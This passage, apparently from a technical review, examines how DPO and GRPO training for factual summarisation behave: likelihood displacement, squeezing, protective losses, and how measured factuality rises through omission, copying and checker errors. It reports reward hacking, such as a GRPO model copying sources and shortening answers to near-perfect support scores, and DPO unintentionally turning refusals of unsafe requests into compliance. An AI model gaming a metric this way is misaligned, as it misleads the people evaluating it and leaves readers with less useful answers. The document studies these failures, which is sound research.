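A loss that uses finer labels is more exposed to checker mistakes. If it lowered the probability of only the claims that Liu and colleagues' clinical checker flagged with high confidence, about seven in ten of those claims would be correct. Lowering the probability of everything in the dispreferred summary is less precise, but a correct claim there has a good chance of also appearing in preferred summaries, which offsets the decrease. Mask-DPO can remove this offset. If a checker always flags a certain abbreviation, Mask-DPO leaves it out of the loss in preferred texts and penalises it in dispreferred ones, so nothing raises its probability.

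Gu and colleagues tested SePO, which uses a separate model to estimate a reward for each token. With the model that SePO's developers had released, it scored 58.5, ten points below ordinary DPO. Gu and colleagues suspect that the token-scoring model did worse because it had not been trained for their task. TDPO, another token-level method, scored 71.0, only slightly better than DPO.

### Measured effects on fluency

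If DPO penalises well-formed phrases, the model's summaries might become less fluent. Few studies of factuality measure this. Seethakantha and colleagues asked clinicians to rate fluency out of 5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.05 both before and after DPO, while its coherence rose from 3.83 to 4.28. Automatic judges also found almost no change in fluency for Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B.

DPO training may still have missed a gain in fluency. When the untrained model revised its summaries with help from MedCAT, the detector behind the training pairs, clinicians rated their fluency at 4.58. The preferred summaries in those pairs were therefore probably more fluent than the first drafts, but the DPO model did not learn this from them. Seethakantha and colleagues suggest that it learned a general preference for factual text at the expense of finer points of style. With so few notes, the difference could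 also have other causes.

The clearest drop in fluency appeared in GPT-4's evaluation of Tian and colleagues' model trained on FactScore rankings. Tian and colleagues did not test whether penalising correct phrases caused the drop.

Gu and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of Mask-DPO's output, meaning how unpredictable the text is to a language model. Average perplexity fell from 44.2 to 34.9 after training, which they take as a sign that quality did not suffer. Lower perplexity can also mean that the text has become more formulaic. In their printed example, the answer before training is in ordinary paragraphs, and the answer after training is a list of stock headings. They give no perplexity for plain DPO, so their results do not measure whether the mask protects fluent text.

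## How a preferred summary can become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss has fallen but the average log-likelihood of the preferred outputs is lower than before training. How harmful this is depends on which texts become more likely instead.

### A case with three outputs

To choose the next token, a language model turns the source and the tokens so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, called its output vector. The model multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results to get the token's raw score. It then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

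Suppose a model has only three possible outputs and each vector has two numbers. The preferred output has the vector (2, 1), the dispreferred output has (2, −1), and a third output, outside the pair, has (0, 3). The hidden state starts at (2, 0), so the scores are 4, 4 and 0.

Moving the hidden state along (0, 2), the difference between the first two vectors, widens the gap fastest. The table shows how the three probabilities change.

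| Hidden state | Gap | Preferred | Dispreferred | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| (2, 3) | 6 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 0.88 |

At (2, 3), the scores are 7, 1 and 9. The preferred output's score has risen by 3, but the third output's score has risen by 9 because its vector has the largest component in the direction of the move. With beta at 0.1, the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.44, and the pair still has a weight of 0.35, so training would continue.

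The preferred output's probability did rise at first. Stopping at a gap of 2 would have given the best result, but the loss doesn't identify that point. With the same beta, IPO's target gap would be 5, where the preferred output's probability has dropped to 0.27.

The outcome also depends on whether training changes the hidden state or the output vectors. If the hidden state stays at (2, 0) and only the output vectors change, a gap of 6 gives scores of 7, 1 and 0, and the preferred output's probability rises to 0.997. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, prove a similar result for single-token outputs when hidden states are fixed. Real training changes both, so the preferred output's probability may rise or fall.

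### Teaching a model to prefer "No" to "Never"

Razin and colleagues found displacement in a very simple experiment. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to reply with a single token showing whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and some of the tokens whose probability rose.

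| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No, after a space | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes | – |
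| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |

When the preferred and rejected replies were opposites, the probability that the preferred reply lost went to other spellings of it, which is harmless. When the two replies were near-synonyms, much of the lost probability went to replies with the opposite meaning.

One possible explanation is that output vectors often encode meaning. The vectors for "No" and "Never" both encode refusal, so subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared meaning. The remaining direction may have little to do with "No", and tokens whose vectors lie along it gain probability. Something similar could happen with two summaries of the invented discharge note that differ only in the dose, because the subtraction would largely remove the patient, the illness and the drug.

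Other researchers had blamed displacement on long outputs, large datasets, limited model capacity or the SFT stage that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues found it even with a single prompt and one-token replies, so neither long outputs nor large datasets are necessary. They also got similar results from models that had skipped SFT, and with IPO in place of DPO.

### When two responses are too alike

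Write g⁺ for the gradient of the preferred summary's log-likelihood and g⁻ for that of the dispreferred one. As Yuan and colleagues show, one small DPO step changes the two log-likelihoods roughly in proportion to

preferred: |g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻

dispreferred: g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²

The dot product g⁺·g⁻ is large when the same changes to the model make both summaries more likely. Suppose |g⁺|² is 4, |g⁻|² is 9 and g⁺·g⁻ is 5. The log-probability of the preferred summary then falls by 1 unit and that of the dispreferred summary by 4, so the gap widens by 3 even though both fall. If the preferred summary had the larger gradient, both could rise. Yuan and colleagues often found that the dispreferred text had the larger gradient, which explains why both commonly fall.

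They also showed that when two responses differ by one word in the middle, the words after it can lose probability. Suppose the model gives "warfarin" a probability of 0.9 after the correct dose and 0.8 after the wrong one. The pull on a word's raw score is one minus its probability, so training pulls the score for "warfarin" up by 0.1 in the preferred summary and down by 0.2 in the dispreferred one. If changes to the score in one context carry over fully to the other, the word becomes slightly less likely in both. These losses add up as more words follow the edit.

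Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short messages. The preferred answer became more likely when the answers were single words ("Positive" against "Negative"), but less likely when they were "Positive sentiment" against "Negative sentiment". Its probability fell further when "based on my judgement" was added.

To predict which pairs will cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred summary, and H⁻ the same for the dispreferred one. Then

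CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − |H⁺|²

The score has the same form as the change in the preferred summary's log-likelihood, with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score means more displacement. Computing it takes one pass through the dataset and no training.

They tested the score on two collections of chatbot responses, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each of three models, they chose sets of 512 pairs at five score levels, from lowest to highest, and trained on each set separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the sets by score exactly matched ranking them by how much likelihood the preferred responses lost. Preferred responses became less likely after training on high-scoring pairs and more likely after training on low-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict whether preferred responses would become less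 likely.

Length may be part of the reason. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between hidden states from different responses were positive, so extra tokens in the dispreferred response usually raise the score. As an extreme case, suppose every hidden state is the same vector of length 1 and the preferred summary has 10 tokens. The score is then 120 − 100 = 20 if the dispreferred summary has 12 tokens, and 80 − 100 = −20 if it has 8.

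Two identical summaries score 0, which is the highest possible score if H⁻ is no longer than H⁺. A near-identical pair is therefore about as risky as a pair of equal length can be. A pair can score higher if its dispreferred summary is much longer, so anyone checking a dataset for displacement should look at length as well as wording.

### From refusing to complying

Displacement did serious damage when Razin and colleagues trained chatbots to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a judge model marked which were refusals. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind. The models already refused often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

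DPO was meant to make the models refuse more, but it lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drop was similar on new requests. As the preferred refusals became less likely, some of their probability went to responses that complied.

The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting the scores for length. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more brought the drop back. The drawback of this filter is that it discards at least 85% of the data.

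Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have low scores, so a simpler rule that keeps only such pairs might have much of the same effect as filtering by score. For summaries, the equivalent rule would drop pairs in which both summaries are faithful or both contain errors. Liu and colleagues' clinical filter comes close, because it requires a wide difference in the number of supported and contradicted claims.

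### When displacement is harmless

A fall in likelihood does no harm if the probability goes to texts that are just as good. Summaries have many such alternatives, because the same facts can be worded in many ways. A summary with a log-likelihood of −20 has a probability of about two in a billion, so the model would almost never write that exact text. If its log-likelihood falls to −21 as probability moves from "take amoxicillin 500 mg three times daily" to "amoxicillin 500 mg, three times a day", the patient still gets the same instructions.

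Kim and colleagues found that a close paraphrase of the preferred response became more likely after a training step on one pair. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved general chatbots, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting.

A drop in the preferred summary's likelihood could accompany an improvement in factuality. If that summary is a human reference containing a fact its source does not support, the model improves by moving to a more faithful wording. The drop is a warning sign, but someone still has to read the model's summaries to judge whether they are more or less factual.

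### Pushing down text that was already unlikely

A preferred summary can also become less likely when training lowers the probability of a mistake that the model would hardly ever make. Lowering one token's log-probability raises the raw score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains the most, whether or not it is right. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland (2024) with identifying this effect, which they called the squeezing effect.

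Suppose a model is about to write the dose in a summary of the invented note, and its most probable token is wrong. The table shows the effect of one gradient step that lowers the probability of a single token, with a step size of 5 to make the change easy to see.

| Dose | Before | After lowering "50" | After lowering "250" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| 500 (correct) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
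| 750 (wrong) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 50 (wrong) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Lowering the probability of the rare error, 50, makes the common error more likely and cuts the probability of the correct dose to a third of what it was. If the common error's probability is lowered instead, the correct dose becomes the most likely answer. This is another reason to use pairs that contain the model's own mistakes.

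DPO also raises the preferred summary's probability, which cancels squeezing at positions where the two summaries have identical preceding tokens. Squeezing is therefore mainly a risk after the summaries diverge, especially in full rewrites.

DPO gives a pair less weight once the model can tell its two texts apart, which should limit the damage. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that read both images and text, argues that this is often not enough. When the dispreferred text is an "easy negative", to which the model already assigns a low probability, the loss is small but the remaining downward push can still be large and noisy.

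*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. But in the three-output example, the dispreferred output started with a probability of 0.50, so displacement does not require the dispreferred output to be unlikely. The paper attributes squeezing to the downward updates, whose errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. It proposes sharpness-aware minimisation, which takes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, steering training away from sharply curved regions.

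### Losses that protect the preferred summary

The simplest protection is to add an SFT term to the DPO loss:

L = L(DPO) − λ log P(y⁺ | x)

λ sets the strength of the extra push on the preferred summary, which must be neither too weak nor too strong. With the earlier gradients (|g⁺|² = 4, |g⁻|² = 9 and g⁺·g⁻ = 5) and beta at 0.1, the preferred summary's probability rises at the start of training only if λ is above 0.0125, and the dispreferred summary's probability rises too if λ is above 0.04. The DPO part of the gradient shrinks as the model learns the pair, so a fixed λ gradually turns training into ordinary SFT.

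DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred summary falls below its starting likelihood. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give,

L = −log σ(m − λ max(0, log P₀(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁺ | x)))

where m is the DPO margin. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead weaken the push on the dispreferred summary. They multiply its log ratio by a number f between 0 and 1:

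L = −log σ(β log [P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)] − f β log [P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)])

The table applies these losses to the earlier worked example, with beta at 0.1. Both summaries start at a log-likelihood of −20 and end either at −17 and −23 or at −21 and −27.

| Loss | Start | Preferred rises | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| DPO with SFT term, λ = 0.02 | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
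| DPO-Positive, λ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

All three alternatives favour the outcome in which the preferred summary becomes more likely, but at this setting only DPO-Positive scores the other outcome as worse than no training.

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on human-labelled TL;DR summaries with several losses. Under DPO, both the preferred and dispreferred summaries tended to become less likely. Under DPO-Positive and three losses with an SFT term, the preferred summaries consistently became more likely.

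Yang and colleagues analyse a trade-off in DPO-Shift: protecting the preferred summary also slows the growth of the margin between the two summaries. With the same gradients as before and f at 0.8, the preferred summary stops falling, but a step widens the margin by 2.2 instead of 3. On UltraFeedback, they calculated that weakening the downward push would help the preferred response in 71.4% of pairs and reduce the gain in the margin in 81.7%. They recommend keeping f close to 1. In their tests, DPO-Shift did better than DPO on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. As an example of poor preference data, they cite an UltraFeedback pair in which both responses were "Female."

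All these protections have a weakness when the preferred summaries are human references. Each protection raises or helps maintain the likelihood of the whole summary, including any claim the source does not support.

### A penalty that resists displacement

Pipano and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty in DPO's derivation. The DPO loss allows this penalty to cover only the responses in the dataset. They prove that in that case, if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best solutions cut the probability of the dataset's responses to at most 37% of its original value. This figure is 1/e, where the function behind the KL penalty is lowest. They call a penalty displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at 100% or above. This property is necessary for preventing displacement, but they have not shown that it is sufficient.

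Their own loss, SquaredPO, meets the condition. Write r for a summary's probability divided by its original probability. The margin becomes

m = β (log r⁺) / r⁺ − β (log r⁻) / r⁻

Dividing by r in effect gives each summary its own beta, which grows as the summary becomes less likely. If the preferred summary falls to 37% of its original probability, its beta is 2.7 times as large. The division also makes the margin grow quickly as the dispreferred summary becomes less likely. With beta at 0.01, lowering that summary's log-likelihood by 3 and leaving the preferred one unchanged gives a margin of 0.6, compared with 0.03 under DPO. SquaredPO therefore needs a much smaller gap before the pair loses influence. It also gives no reward for making the preferred summary more than 2.7 times as likely as it was originally, because (log r)/r peaks there.

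They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR preferences and asked GPT-4 to compare its summaries with those of the untrained model.

| Passes through the data | DPO wins | SquaredPO wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided the damage from long training, but it hardly improved on the untrained model. Preferred summaries still lost likelihood, though less than under DPO. Of the preferred summaries that became less likely in the first pass, 99.6% continued to lose likelihood in each of the next three passes with DPO, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. The researchers used settings typical for DPO and did not tune them for SquaredPO, which may have limited its performance. They did not measure faithfulness separately.

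### Likelihoods in a study of faithfulness

Few studies of summarisation track the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected summaries during training. Yuan and colleagues did so on TL;DR, but they used human preferences and did not test faithfulness. Pipano and colleagues report only the preferred summaries' likelihoods. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence because it tracks both likelihoods with synthetic pairs and also measures faithfulness.

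The researchers fine-tuned a model on half of a dataset and used the other half to make pairs, with human references as the preferred texts. They generated each dispreferred text one token at a time. Each token usually came from the fine-tuned model, but with probability α it came from the original pre-trained model, which was not given the source. The resulting texts were fluent but contained unsupported details, and a higher α produced more of these details.

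Their likelihood curves for Llama-2-7B show three patterns, both on descriptions of tables and on SAMSum, a set of summarised chat conversations.

- With a low α, both texts lost likelihood and the trained model began to repeat itself.
- With α around 0.5, the references kept their likelihood while the dispreferred texts lost theirs. Faithfulness improved most in this range.
- With a high α, the model could easily tell the two texts apart, and training changed it little.

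At the chosen settings, Llama-2-7B's AlignScore was 83.7 on SAMSum and 65.1 on XSum, compared with 80.7 and 56.3 after ordinary SFT on the full dataset.

The results with a high α do not fit the warning about easy negatives. These texts were easy to reject but did little harm, perhaps because the weight shrank before training had changed much. The collapse with a low α fits the theory better, but similarity may not be the cause. With α near 0, the dispreferred text is the model's usual output, and nobody has checked that it is less faithful than the reference. DPO then lowers the probability of what the model normally writes in favour of human style, which could damage the model's fluency even if the two texts share few words.

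Duong and colleagues also tried ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term, on the table descriptions. It gave much the same faithfulness scores as DPO. Keeping the preferred text from becoming less likely may add little once the pairs are well chosen.

### Why near-identical pairs can still work

Ye and colleagues got their largest gain from near-identical summaries, with BART on XSum, even though such summaries should be risky in theory. Other results are less encouraging. For example, Choi and colleagues blamed a collapse on the similarity between summaries, and entity swaps alone did not help in *TrueBrief*.

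One explanation is that the lost probability went to better summaries. In the three-output example, the third output gained because its vector pointed along the difference between the other two. If the labels are accurate, then on average over many pairs that difference should point towards text that the source supports. The texts that gain could then be more faithful than either summary in a pair. AlignScore is calculated on what the model writes, so it could rise even as the preferred summaries became less likely.

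This would also explain why BART gained so much from the metrics' labels and almost nothing from always labelling the top beam-search candidate as preferred. With that rule, the average difference between preferred and rejected summaries may not have pointed towards supported text.

Training may also have stopped before the preferred summaries began to lose probability. Ye and colleagues had only about 700 pairs after filtering, and the gradients of two near-identical summaries mostly cancel, so each pair changes the model only slightly. In the three-output example, the preferred output became more likely until the gap reached 2. DPO's results on TL;DR also got worse with more passes through the data.

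Tracking both likelihoods in a run like Ye and colleagues' would help to separate these explanations. If AlignScore rose while the preferred summaries became less likely, the gain must have come from texts outside the pairs. If the preferred summaries were still becoming more likely when training ended, a longer run would show whether the improvement lasts. Tracking the likelihoods of a faithful paraphrase and a version with a wrong dose alongside each pair would show more directly where the probability goes.

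## What is lost when measured factuality rises

A model can raise its score on AlignScore and similar metrics by making fewer claims, by copying sentences from the source, or by making errors that they miss. None of these makes the model better at reporting facts in its own words.

### Saying less

Suppose a hospital note contains ten important facts and a summary of it makes ten claims. Eight claims are true, each covering a different important fact, and two are false. Precision, the share of claims that the source supports, and recall, the share of important facts that the summary covers, are both 80%.

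After factuality training, the model drops two of the ten claims, one false and one true. Seven of the remaining eight are true, so precision rises from 80% to 87.5%, but recall falls from 80% to 70% and F1 slips from 0.80 to 0.78. A faithfulness metric reflects only the rise in precision. Whether the change is an improvement depends on which claims were dropped. Removing an invented instruction to stop blood pressure tablets may be worth losing the date of an X-ray, but not the date of a follow-up appointment.

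Ye and colleagues' models seem to show this trade-off. They had ChatGPT compare the trained models' summaries with the starting models' on 500 documents from each dataset, judging informativeness, coherence and legibility as well as factuality. The table shows the trained models' win rates and their gains in AlignScore.

| Model | XSum, gain | XSum, win rate | TL;DR, gain | TL;DR, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
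| BART | 24.7 | 51.4% | 9.3 | 47.2% |
| GPT-J | 16.1 | 44.2% | 4.2 | 46.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2.6 | 42.0% | 2.1 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 0.7 | 39.0% | 1.8 | 40.8% |

With 500 comparisons, chance could explain any win rate between about 46% and 54%, so three of the eight results are ties and five are losses. The models whose AlignScore rose least lost most often. Perhaps all four models began to leave out detail, and only the older ones gained enough accuracy to make up for it. The reasons ChatGPT gave mostly concerned detail, but nobody counted how many source facts the summaries had lost.

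*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) measured omissions. Thirteen models summarised about 14,000 documents, including news, reports, meetings and medical papers. Llama-3-70B then gave each summary three scores: faithfulness (the share of sentences that the source supports), completeness (the share of key facts included) and conciseness (the share of sentences that contain a key fact). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on pairs of summaries ranked by one score or by the average of all three.

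| Pairs ranked by | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 86.4 | 58.3 | 45.0 |
| Faithfulness | 94.2 | 57.7 | 68.6 |
| Completeness | 84.6 | 64.0 | 43.8 |
| Conciseness | 87.7 | 49.3 | 89.2 |
| Average of the three | 93.1 | 61.4 | 65.9 |

Training for faithfulness alone lowered completeness by only 0.6 points, while training for conciseness lowered it by 9. Ranking by the average kept most of the gain in faithfulness and also improved completeness, so summaries can become more faithful without leaving more out.

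The source of the pairs matters too. Completeness fell to 52.0 when Song and colleagues used 5,000 pairs from SYNFAC-EDIT, but rose to 60.6 when they used 5,000 of their own. The fall may be because SYNFAC-EDIT's pairs come from hospital notes and most of the test documents do not. On nursing notes for heart failure patients, *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) reports that DPO improved both accuracy and completeness.

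### Why omissions escape the judges

Language models are poor at noticing what a text leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. They tested eight ways of prompting a model to score each note against the transcript of the consultation. The judges scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. If such a judge labelled preference pairs, a summary that omitted a drug allergy could be almost as likely to be preferred as one that included it.

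Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not fix this. Listing the facts in the transcript first, then checking the note for each one, helped somewhat. One version of this method flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones. Another flagged 25% and 3%. Song and colleagues' completeness score also uses a list of key facts, which may be why training on their pairs could improve completeness at all.

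Omissions are common even in ordinary machine-written summaries. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions in 25 summaries of hospital stays and agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the summaries. A training method that rewards only precision does not reward the model for including the missing information.

### Copying the source

Choi and colleagues saw copying increase when they ran MPO for three rounds. In each round, the preferred summaries were beam-search outputs from the previous round's model, and the dispreferred ones were random samples from the original model. They lowered the sampling temperature from 5 to 3 and then to 1, which made the pairs harder to tell apart as the model improved.

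Two metrics measured how much the summaries copied from their sources. Extractive fragment coverage is the share of a summary's words that belong to passages also found in the source. MINT measures abstractiveness and is higher when a summary shares less of its wording with the source. Over the three rounds, the summaries copied more from their sources and their faithfulness scores rose.

One example is a Reddit post by someone who hopes to become an anaesthetist. The original model's summary ends with the writer wondering about "going about it the right way", a doubt that the post does not express. About 71% of that summary's words appear in the post. The third-round summary copies the post's title in full and adds one sentence made of phrases from the post, so 100% of its words appear there. It is more faithful, but a reader learns little from it beyond the title.

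Choi and colleagues trace the drift to the preferred summaries. Beam search looks for text with a high overall probability. Copied text often qualifies because the rest of a source sentence is easy to predict after the first few words. The original model's beam-search summaries were already slightly extractive. Training towards them made the next model copy a little more, and its beam-search summaries then became the preferred texts for the following round. Random samples at high temperature share few words with the source, so the preferred summary also copied more than the rejected one in nearly every pair.

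A short formula shows how much copying can raise a score. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied long answers based on retrieved passages. If c is the share of sentences that a model copies, then

share supported = A + c × (C − A)

where C is the share of copied sentences that the passages support and A is the same share for sentences the model writes itself. In one human-labelled dataset, the passages did not support 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of the others. Raising c from 20% to 80% would therefore lift the score from 89.9% to 96.0%, although the model's own sentences would be no more reliable than before.

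Some copying is desirable. For example, a discharge summary should repeat a dose exactly. But a patient gains little from a summary that copies the doctor's abbreviations. Copying whole sentences also leaves less room for other facts.

DPO does not always increase copying. Song and colleagues measured how much of each summary's wording was new, and found that the average score barely changed after DPO (0.696 before, 0.691 after). SFT on the best available summaries lowered it to 0.588. Their preferred and dispreferred summaries came from the same mix of thirteen models, so the two groups may not have differed in copying as consistently as they did in MPO.

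### Suiting the metric

A checker's score reflects both a summary's faithfulness and the checker's mistakes. When the checker labels training pairs, the model learns from both. If a closely related checker then grades the trained model, it will make many of the same mistakes, so the measured gain in factuality will be larger than the real gain.

Suppose 20 of a model's 100 summaries contain an error both checkers detect, and another 10 contain an error both miss. The score is 80, but only 70 summaries are faithful. After training, the number of summaries with detected errors falls to 5, and the number with missed errors rises to 20. The score is now 95, but only 75 summaries are faithful, so 10 of the 15 points gained are false.

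This risk applies to the results of Ye and colleagues, who used entailment metrics both to label pairs and to grade the models. They also ran a check less closely related to the labels, asking ChatGPT to classify the errors in each summary. Many more summaries had no errors by this check after training, so at least some of the gain is probably real.

Longer training can make the problem worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tracked models trained on human preferences between TL;DR summaries, with GPT-4 comparing their summaries with the references. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. At settings that allowed a lot of movement, they often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The curve fits a formula first used for RLHF:

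quality = d × (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are fitted constants. Quality peaks when log d equals a/b − 1. If a is 2 and b is 1, quality peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to its starting value at d = 7.4.

Neither the DPO loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted its win rate, so these statistics were little help in anticipating the decline. Engineers who want to stop training near the peak therefore need a measure of quality that was not used in training.

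### What human readers found

Song and colleagues ran the most informative human evaluation, because Llama-3-70B had both labelled their pairs and graded their models. Three crowd workers assessed each of 70 summaries per model, checking facts in one task and coverage of key facts in another. According to the workers, DPO on the averaged scores raised faithfulness from 90.2 to 98.0, completeness from 63.6 to 69.7 and conciseness from 78.4 to 95.9. The gains in faithfulness and completeness were at least as large as those in the automatic evaluation.

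Choi and colleagues' evaluation gave a less clear result. Ten students at their university compared summaries of 100 Reddit posts by GPT-J trained with MPO and GPT-J trained with DPO on human preferences. They found a consistency problem only in the MPO summary for 29 posts, only in the DPO summary for 36, in both for 25 and in neither for 10. Chance could easily explain the gap between 29 and 36. The researchers had also chosen the posts so that each model had the higher AlignScore on half of them, which makes the sample better suited to testing AlignScore than to comparing the models.

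MPO had no advantage in overall quality over the model trained on human preferences. GPT-3.5 chose MPO's beam-search summaries in 47.3% of comparisons, even though they had a higher average AlignScore.

The clinicians in Seethakantha and colleagues' study and the reviewers in Liu and colleagues' also found fewer errors after DPO, so human evaluations have mostly shown the same direction of change as the metrics. But the samples were small, and the researchers who developed each method also organised its evaluation.

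### DPO and online reinforcement learning on long answers

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas online reinforcement learning keeps scoring new outputs as the model changes. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for online reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes a group of outputs and a reward function scores them. Training raises the probability of outputs that score above the group's average and lowers that of outputs below it. If three summaries have rewards of 9, 7 and 5, GRPO makes the first more likely and the third less likely, and leaves the second alone. It uses the size of each difference in reward, while a preference label records only which output is better.

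*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which appeared in August 2025 and was revised in July 2026, compares the two methods. Its task is writing long answers to questions, not summaries. A checker called VeriScore splits each answer into claims and looks for support in web search results. The researchers first used SFT to teach Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering. They then continued with either DPO, on 3,700 length-matched pairs ranked by precision, or GRPO with this reward:

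F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. λ and μ set the weights of the second and third terms.

The relevance term addresses a problem from early experiments, where the model gave facts that were correct but off topic. When the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

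The table gives averages over six benchmarks. GPT-4o judged the win rates against the original model.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
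| GRPO, all three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO, all three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The paper mainly compares DPO with GRPO trained on precision and relevance rewards. Their precision is almost the same, but GRPO's win rate is 16.6 points higher. This comparison changes the reward as well as the algorithm, because the DPO pairs were ranked by precision alone. With only the precision reward, GRPO's win rate was 5.7 points higher than DPO's, and adding relevance contributed the other 10.9. Most of the advantage may therefore come from the relevance reward. The researchers did not try ranking the DPO pairs by relevance too.

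Rewarding precision alone did not make GRPO's answers less detailed, perhaps because the extra 1 in the denominator of the first term favours longer answers. An answer with one correct claim and no errors scores only 0.5, while one with 50 correct claims and no errors scores 0.98.

The study had no human evaluation. GRPO needed much more computing power than DPO, with 40 processors for training and generation and another 32 for checking claims. The DPO run used 16, although the researchers had to score its candidate answers beforehand.

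### When the reward is easy to exploit

Online training can also make a flawed reward more harmful. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise the share of its sentences that the retrieved passages support. The table gives results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. The last column shows how many of the expected short answers appeared in the generated text.

| Training | Supported | Copied | Words | Expected answers |
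|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 41.8% |
| DPO | 94.6% | 53.4% | 55.7 | 41.8% |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4% | 44.9% | 59.7 | 43.8% |

GRPO reached a nearly perfect score by copying most of its words and cutting its answers to about a fifth of their original length. DPO did both to a lesser degree, probably because its pairs were fixed. Pairing answers with similar amounts of copying reduced copying but did not eliminate it. The KL penalty held copying near its starting level, but the model refused to answer 14.7% of questions, up from 6.1% before training.

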